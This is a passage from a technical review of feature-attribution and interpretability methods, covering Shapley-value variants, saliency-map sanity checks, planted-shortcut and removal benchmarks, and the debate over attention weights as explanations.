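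"No better than random guessing" thus describes the worst case over a class of models. It does not mean that SHAP gives the wrong direction half of the time on the models people actually train. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover the direction from the score by checking whether the feature is above or below its average, but without some knowledge of this kind, the score does not guarantee anything about the direction.

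SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the proof that they fail relies on this. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Experiments, replies and the direct alternative

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to three tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and algorithmic recourse, or telling people what to change to get a different decision. They report their experiments as ROC curves, without a table of error rates. A ROC curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false alarm rate as the threshold varies, and guessing gives a diagonal line. The experiments are therefore better suited to comparing methods than to estimating how often a bank or a hospital would be misled.

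They also criticise a use of attribution in clinical trials. Trial designers need to know what would happen if they changed something, such as the blood-test result required to take part, and they can't learn that from a comparison with a baseline.

They propose instead to define the task precisely and then query the model directly, which they find can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. For $3x-2x^2$, one run at $x=1.1$ shows whether that increase raises the output. With many features, the user has to decide which ones to vary, how far, and in what combinations. These runs take little compute for a credit model and a great deal for a large language model, though a narrower question needs fewer runs.

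*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributions for groups of features, calls the theorem unsurprising, arguing that nobody expects a linear explanation to capture a highly non-linear model. It offers its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for grouped attributions. The objection partly applies to the general theorem, which does need functions that can curve freely. But the curve of a quadratic, $3x-2x^2$, was enough to reverse the sign.

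Another response is to give up completeness and linearity. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main reason for designing a method that has neither property. The theorem doesn't apply to that method, but its scores still need evidence of their own. The plain gradient isn't complete either. At $x=1$ it is $-1$ for $3x-2x^2$ and $+1$ for $x^2-x$, which is the right direction in both cases, but it is reliable only for small changes.

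### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Querying a model with different inputs shows how its output changes, but not whether the same change would have the same effect outside the model.

Suppose a clinic weighs its patients with their clothes on, and a model estimates body weight as $x_1-x_2$, where $x_1$ is the reading on the scale and $x_2$ is the weight of the clothes. If heavier patients don't wear heavier clothes, $x_2$ is unrelated to body weight, but subtracting it corrects $x_1$. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises methods including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients for giving importance to suppressors. A nonzero score for $x_2$ is correct as a claim about the model, because raising $x_2$ by a kilogram while leaving $x_1$ unchanged lowers the estimate by a kilogram. In the clinic, however, a patient who puts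 on another kilogram of clothes raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by a kilogram, so the estimate stays the same.

A real-world change to a feature may change the prediction without changing the outcome. If a model forecasts storms from a barometer reading, moving the needle by hand changes the forecast but not the weather. The question "What would changing this feature do?" can therefore mean several things.

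| What changes | What one measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The number fed to the program | The prediction | An extra kilogram typed in for clothes lowers the estimate |
| The feature in the world, with its effects on other features | The prediction | An extra kilogram of real clothes leaves the estimate unchanged |
| The feature in the world, with its effects on other features | The outcome | Moving the barometer needle does not affect the storm |

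*FADO* (2026) distinguishes predictive attribution, which identifies the features a model uses, from causal attribution, which identifies the features worth intervening on. It ranks features by their estimated effect on the outcome. Someone who wants to lower a patient's actual risk needs that kind of ranking, which even a perfect account of the model would not provide.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

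Researchers have disagreed for years about how Shapley values should handle absent features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the disagreement with a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the two features are always equal, and both are 0 or both are 1 with equal probability. The table gives the values at the input $(1,1)$.

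| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no feature known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only $x_2$ known | 1 | 1/2 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of $x_1$** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Score of $x_2$** | 1/4 | 0 |

The two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The conditional version averages over the cases in which $x_2$ is 1. Since $x_1$ is also 1 in all of them, the average is 1, and the two features split the credit equally. The interventional version, also called marginal, sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ from its usual distribution, so the average stays at 1/2 and $x_2$ gets no credit.

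Shapley values satisfy an axiom that gives an irrelevant feature a score of zero, yet $x_2$ scores 1/4. Janzing and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the axiom applies to the table of outputs for each set of known features. In the conditional column, learning $x_2$ changes the output from 1/2 to 1, so $x_2$ is relevant to the table even though it is irrelevant to $f$. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values does not determine how to fill in the table, because it applies only after someone has made that choice.

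Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number fed into the program. Overwriting that number does not change the other inputs, however the features are causally related in the world, so the only causal fact needed is that the inputs cause the output. On this view, SHAP's shortcut of treating features as independent gives the right quantity, and attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately were a mistake.

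The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add little to this argument. The researchers compared interventional and conditional scores on linear models, took $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ as the true attribution, and found that the interventional scores were closer to it. But for a linear model that expression is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so the conditional scores could not have been closer.

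In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index (BMI). BMI got no credit under interventional scores but some under conditional scores, because it is correlated with features the model did use. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers removed.

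Chen and colleagues also compared the two versions on loans and genes. In the loan test, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to their average values one by one, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As they explain, this follows from the form of a linear model, and an applicant cannot set their age to the average anyway.

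In the gene test, the researchers used real expression data for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. Interventional scores improved similarly when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features. This approach took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

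The gene result is a good reason to spread credit across correlated genes when looking for candidates to test in a laboratory. It doesn't show that a conditional score measures causation, because a gene that is only correlated with a causal one also gets credit.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious flaws in both conditional and interventional Shapley values. The conditional version needs a model of how the features are related. The interventional version runs the model being explained on combinations of features that may never occur, such as teenage grandmothers, an example given in *Rational Shapley Values* (2021).

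Interventional scores can depend on combinations of features that never occur in real inputs. Let $h=x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$, with the same two features that are always equal. On every real input, $h$ gives the same output as $f=x_1$, and the conditional scores at $(1,1)$ are again 1/4 and 1/4. The interventional scores are 5.5 and $-5$, because they depend on what $h$ does with inputs such as $(1,0)$. Those scores correctly describe the program, and they would matter if someone entered such an input by mistake or on purpose, but they are misleading as an account of the model's ordinary behaviour. The interventional version is still the better choice for studying what a network computes, but a user should know how much of a score comes from inputs that the model will never receive.

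Correlated features also complicate feature rankings. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly copies, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on $x_1$ and the other on $x_2$. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, and call the order within such a pair a coin flip. They checked the mathematics with the proof checker Lean. They propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models.

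### Adding the causal relations between features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object to treating the inputs as if changing one never changed another. Their version keeps Pearl's $do$ operator but applies it to the features in the world:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

For the model $f=x_1$ with two equal features, the score now depends on why they are equal. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and each feature scores 1/4. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a common cause produces both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the scores are 1/2 and 0. In all three cases, conditional scores are 1/4 each and interventional scores are 1/2 and 0, so neither reflects the difference. Heskes and colleagues also separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features.

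Heskes and colleagues give a real example, a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional scores attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also give credit to the season, which affects the temperature. They therefore explain the two days differently, because 13 degrees is cool for October in Washington and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues argue that this matches how people explain events, but leave user studies to future work.

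The method requires at least a partial causal ordering of the features, and a way to tell common causes from mutual influence. Even a complete causal graph and unlimited data do not always determine the effect of an intervention. Frye and colleagues propose a related method, asymmetric Shapley values, which uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues show that it can be unstable. In their example, a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores 1/4. Placing $x_1$ before $x_2$ in the causal order, with a link of zero strength between them, changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$.

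Heskes and colleagues present their causal Shapley values as estimates of a feature's total effect "on the target". Strictly, the values concern the model's prediction of the target. For example, a causal Shapley value could correctly credit a barometer for a storm forecast, even though the barometer does not cause the storm.

### Attribution defined as a causal effect

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, start from causal effects instead of adapting an existing score. They treat the network as a system of equations of Pearl's kind and define the attribution of input $x_i$ at the value $\alpha$ as

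$$E\big[y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)\big]-\text{baseline}_i$$

The expectation averages over the other inputs, and the baseline is the average of that expectation over the whole range of $x_i$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues drop completeness because they see no reason for separate causal effects to add up to the output. They assume that the inputs do not cause one another, although a common cause may make them correlated. This assumption fails for recurrent networks that feed their outputs back in as inputs, so for these they rerun the network to find how an intervention changes the later inputs.

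They motivate the averaging with the product $ab$ and the baseline $(2,2)$. Integrated gradients gives $a=3$ a score of about 3.5 when $b=5$ and about 51 when $b=100$, and they call this misleading because $a$ is the same in both cases. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when $b=5$ and 100 when $b=100$, a difference that the average effect does not show.

Averaging can also produce a misleading zero again. For XOR with evenly distributed inputs, the expected output is 1/2 whether $x_1$ is set to 0 or to 1, so the average causal effect of $x_1$ is zero, although flipping it always flips the output. The sign can also still mislead. For $3x-2x^2$ on the range from 0 to 1.5, the average output is 0.75, so the attribution at $x=1$ is $+0.25$ even though the function is falling there. A score defined as a causal effect may therefore not be the effect the user wants to know about.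 But Chattopadhyay and colleagues also estimate the expected output as a curve over the values of $x_i$, which would show the fall for this function.

They tested their scores against integrated gradients on a recurrent network that classified long sequences with 98.94% accuracy. By design, only the first three items determined the correct class. Integrated gradients gave those items scores of 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2, while the causal method gave 0.48, 0.72 and 0. To find out whether the network used the third item, they replaced each of the three with random noise in turn and counted how many of a million predictions changed. Replacing the third item changed none, which supports the causal method's score of 0. Replacing the first changed 1,956 and replacing the second changed 9, although the causal method had scored the second item higher than the first.

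## Saliency maps tested by scrambling weights and planting shortcuts

A saliency map displays the attribution scores of an image's pixels as a heatmap. When the bright pixels lie on a bird in the image, people tend to conclude that the classifier used the bird to make its prediction. Nobody can compare the map with a correct one, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network uses. Researchers have instead tested saliency maps by changing the weights, the training data or the image and observing what happened to the map or the prediction.

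### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned. In their main test, cascading randomisation, they reset the weights to random values layer by layer, from the output towards the input, and recomputed the map after each step. They also tried resetting a single layer and leaving the rest intact. The largest network they tested, Inception v3 trained on ImageNet photographs, took 17 steps to reset. A map that hardly changes is useless for debugging, because a network that has learned nothing would produce nearly the same map.

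They measured the similarity between the old and new maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

Some of the tested methods are variants of the gradient. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back from the output, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses the gradient only as far back as the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse map of regions that raise the class score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps.

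| Method | Map after cascading randomisation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes substantially |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes |

Gradient times input keeps the outline because a black pixel has a value of 0 and scores 0 whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always shows up as a digit. The rank correlation for these methods fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if the scores were signed, but it stayed much higher with absolute values, and a viewer could still make out the bird.

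In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. So a plausible map is not evidence that a network has learned what a zero looks like.

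### Why a map can resemble an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a one-layer convolutional network. The network slides a small filter across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope of this sum with respect to a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an even area they are all on or all off, so the slope is the same everywhere, but at an edge the pattern changes, so the slope changes too.

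A single row of pixels shows this. Let the brightness be 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, and let the filter add each pixel to its left neighbour and subtract its right neighbour. The result is positive everywhere except just left of the edge, where it is $1+1-3=-1$ and the ReLU is off. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 1 in the uniform areas and 0, 0 and 2 at the three pixels around the edge, so it marks the edge even though nobody trained the filter.

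Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. A viewer easily mistakes the reconstruction of a bird for an explanation, because the bird's edges are where people expect the evidence for "bird" to be.

### Replies to the randomisation test

The outcome of a weight-scrambling test can depend on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may reasonably do the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso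 determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso.

Their evidence is a set of example maps for two methods, without similarity scores. These examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. But they don't help someone looking at a photograph of one centred object, because the map for that photograph may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

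The similarity measure matters too. In *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the sanity checks, Sundararajan and Taly examined integrated gradients with its signs intact, and on that test the method passes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more general flaw in SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, one of its factors is

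$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A random-number generator that used the weights as its seed would pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage that has nothing to do with accuracy.

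Binder and colleagues also object to resetting layers from the top down, because this leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output respond to it, so an accurate map leaves the lake dark both before and after the reset. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations unchanged past a layer. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer in such a network, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, so an accurate map should have kept much of its structure. They suggest that resetting from the bottom may be more informative, because it removes the features that the upper layers depend on.

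They also compared the methods by replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation lowered the predicted probability more than the gradient or integrated gradients did, although it had ranked below them under randomisation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through the layers, also lowered the probability more than those two methods. Several of the team helped to invent LRP, but they have no such stake in guided backpropagation. The team concludes that randomisation can show whether the weights affect a map, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

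Results also vary between studies. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Grad-CAM maps again changed a great deal under randomisation, but plain gradient maps, which had passed in 2018, did not change significantly. Researchers can also design a method to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient times input whose maps go almost blank when only the last layer is random. By Binder and colleagues' argument, that change may be too large, since the layers below keep all their learned features.

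Researchers still use the test routinely. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which describes a classifier for plant diseases, reports that Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform after the last stage and the classifier head were randomised. It concludes that the maps focus on the leaf because of learned weights, not edges in the image. That conclusion is reasonable, but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the leaf.

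### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can test whether a saliency map highlights the right pixels only if they know which pixels the network relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) collected photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned the labels at random. They then altered the images in one of the two classes, for example with a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. Because the labels were now unrelated to the birds, a network could do well only by using the alteration.

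The random labels are essential. In an earlier test, the background matched the label perfectly, and another team concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could also do well on the foreground alone, so the perfect match did not prove that the network relied only on the background.

Of 100 networks, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95%. A correct map for these networks would put nearly all of its total absolute score inside the area that the alteration could affect. When that area covered 40% of the image, a random map would put 40% of its score there, and the best method, SHAP, put 69% there on average. This criterion is strict because faint noise over a large background adds up. However, several methods also failed to give the area more score as the network came to rely on it during training.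 The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, although its absence was the evidence for the other class. LIME, for instance, can hide a watermark by switching off part of the image, but cannot add one where it is missing.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, an engineer inspecting a hospital's model usually does not know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on this signal, they added it to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the associated class,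 and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

The table gives their SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on a tagged image, with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
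| Normal network on a tagged image, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal networks, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. All four methods highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they also highlight it considerably when the network ignores it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

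The last row covers the case where an engineer has no tagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. The high similarity for guided backpropagation directly supports that conclusion. The other three methods give different maps for the two networks, but an engineer usually has no normal network for comparison, and a difference in an untagged image can't point to a tag. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

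They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For a network that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew that shortcuts were possible. The maps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for participants who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which scores how much a network depends on concepts the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of any type.

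Planted shortcuts are stronger and neater than most real ones, so a method that misses them is unlikely to do better in a hospital. Finding them doesn't show that a method will work there, since it might still miss real shortcuts. Anyone who already suspects that a network relies on a tag can measure the tag's effect directly, without a saliency map, as Adebayo and colleagues did to select their networks.

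### Removing the top-ranked pixels

A simpler test is to blank out the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the prediction suffers. This can mislead, because an image full of blank pixels looks like nothing in the training data, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

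The remove-and-retrain benchmark (ROAR) deletes the top-ranked pixels from both training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. A better ranking should lower the new networks' accuracy more. The experiments covered 18 versions of the common methods on three collections of photographs, with five networks trained for each setting. Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and usually less. Two methods did far better than random: VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps over noisy copies of an image, and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging.

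Although retraining fixes one problem, it produces a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, the new network can learn to use the other and be just as accurate, so a correct attribution scores poorly. Zhou and colleagues make this objection, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the images, which is only indirectly related to what the original network used.

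The shape of the removed area also has a large effect. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph without using a network to choose the pixels. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% of the time when they removed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels can replace the information in a single missing pixel, but not in a whole missing feature such as the bird's head.

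Blurring a saliency map makes the removed areas more compact but cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet Song and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Without added blur, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may be due to the shape of the removed areas. A later benchmark, ROAD, makes the images more natural by filling removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. Blurring still improved its results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

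Recent applied work still runs into these difficulties. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the results of removal tests depend on patch size, what replaces the patches, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that gave more compact maps. When the test kept only the region Grad-CAM++ highlighted, the network's confidence fell by 97.40% on average, and the paper concludes that the sharper maps are less faithful. That may be right, since the network seems to use the whole hand. But a compact map also leaves more of the image masked, and the figures from Hooker and colleagues show that a network can do very badly on such images even when most of the information remains.

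### Random networks as a statistical baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for chance findings, and found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem on a wider scale. It collects cases in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits gave plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Language models with random weights can even pass tests of causal abstraction.

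They attribute these findings to a lack of identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. Unlike a dead salmon, though, a random network still transforms a real input, and its activations can retain a good deal of information about that input. A probe may correctly detect sentiment in those activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training put it there.

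Their remedy is to apply the same method to $B$ random versions of the network and count the number $k$ of them that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well, is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes, using 20 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer has to beat all of them to pass at the usual 5% level. Using more random networks would give finer p-values.

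For attribution methods, they suggest scoring each network by how well the attributions correlate with the measured effects of interventions. But for a linear model, gradient times input is exactly right about the effect of setting a feature to zero, whether the weights are trained or random. Every network therefore gets a perfect correlation, the p-value is 1, and the test finds no evidence for a method that is entirely correct. Random networks are a good baseline for claims about what a network has learned, but the correlation in the trained network is the relevant evidence for whether the scores match the effects of interventions.

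*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, uses several controls. An edge-like filter that marks small bright spots shows how much of a result comes from the image alone, and networks with random weights show whether the result requires training. The audit then uses ROAD to check whether removing the pixels with the highest saliency lowers the classifier's score more than removing those with the lowest. Another control, which needs no saliency map, fills in the lesion with surrounding tissue, measures the drop in the classifier's score, and subtracts the average drop from filling in same-shaped regions elsewhere in the breast.

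## Attention weights as explanations of text classifiers

Many text classifiers compute something like a saliency map while making a prediction. Their attention layer gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. Researchers often display these weights as a heatmap over the text. If a classifier labels a film review negative and "waste" has the largest weight, a reader might conclude that the model answered "negative" because of "waste". Three papers in 2019 tested conclusions of this kind by editing the weights, and disagreed about what the edits showed.

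### What an attention weight multiplies

In these classifiers, an encoder first turns the words into vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$, called hidden states. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction. The attention layer computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each hidden state, and the output layer receives only their weighted sum. With two classes and output weights $\theta$, the logit (leaving out a constant) is

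$$z=\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t v_t,\qquad v_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

Each position therefore adds $\alpha_t v_t$ to the logit, but a heatmap of the weights leaves out $v_t$. Here is an invented three-word review, where a positive logit means a positive review.

| Word | Value $v_t$ | Model's weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| superb | 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
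| slow | −1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **Logit** | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Film" has by far the largest weight but adds nothing to the logit. If we delete its weight and rescale the other two to sum to 1, the logit rises to 1.67 and the review is still classified as positive. Doing the same with "superb" instead gives a logit of −0.125, which makes the classification negative. The alternative weights give the same logit as the model's own, but the largest is on a word that lowers the logit.

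A second problem with heatmaps is that they label each attention weight with a word, when the weight actually applies to the hidden state at that word's position. A BiLSTM can carry information from "superb" into the hidden state at "film", so a large weight on "film" may reflect the model's use of "superb".

### Editing the weights of trained classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They trained models to classify text, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, which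 avoids the near-zero gradients through a softmax that already puts nearly all its weight on one word.

The table gives the average agreement between rankings (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A range covers the two classes. The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so each hidden state depends on only one word.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
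|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A gradient is only reliable for small changes, so the leave-one-out column is the better test of whether a word mattered. Jain and Wallace concede that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on nearly every task these agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. The results for the averaging encoder suggest that much of the disagreement with attention arises because the other encoders mix information between words.

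Jain and Wallace then overwrote the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights 100 times per text often made little difference to the output, even when one word originally had a large weight. In one negative review, where "waste" had a large weight, the model's output was 0.01 and shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. They found such weights for many texts in every collection. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in them are enough to determine the classification.

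Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer, whatever the encoder has done to the words. Their classifiers predicted the topics of questions and the ratings of reviews, with five or ten classes. In the main design, the last attention layer weighs the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. When Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to zero and rescaled the rest, the predicted class changed for only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset.

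The highest weight usually mattered more than a randomly chosen one, so the weights carry some information. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. This is another case of overdetermination, like the network $y=\max(a,b)$.

To deal with this, they removed hidden states one after another until the class changed, and compared several orders of removal. Removing states in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order. Ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually took fewer still. For every model with an encoder, the number of documents on which the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order was at least 1.6 times the number on which it needed more. In the notation above, that gradient is proportional to $v_t$, the factor missing from the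 heatmap. In models with no encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better.

### Alternatives that a model could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned with the rest of the network, so the weights can't vary freely. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately, and perhaps no single model could produce them all. The search was also too easy. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to choose and only two equations to satisfy: the weights must sum to 1 and the logit must stay the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that people offer attention as *an* explanation, and that a second explanation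 does not make the first one false.

They proposed tests that take these points into account. In one, they retrained each classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) fell by less than 0.01, so those classifiers hardly needed attention and we can't learn much about attention from them. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), a review of the debate, cites Vashishth and colleagues' finding that uniform weights make machine translation much worse. The findings about classifiers may therefore not apply to tasks that depend on attention.

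Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole adversarial models. The loss rewarded a model for reproducing the original's outputs and for using different attention weights:

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

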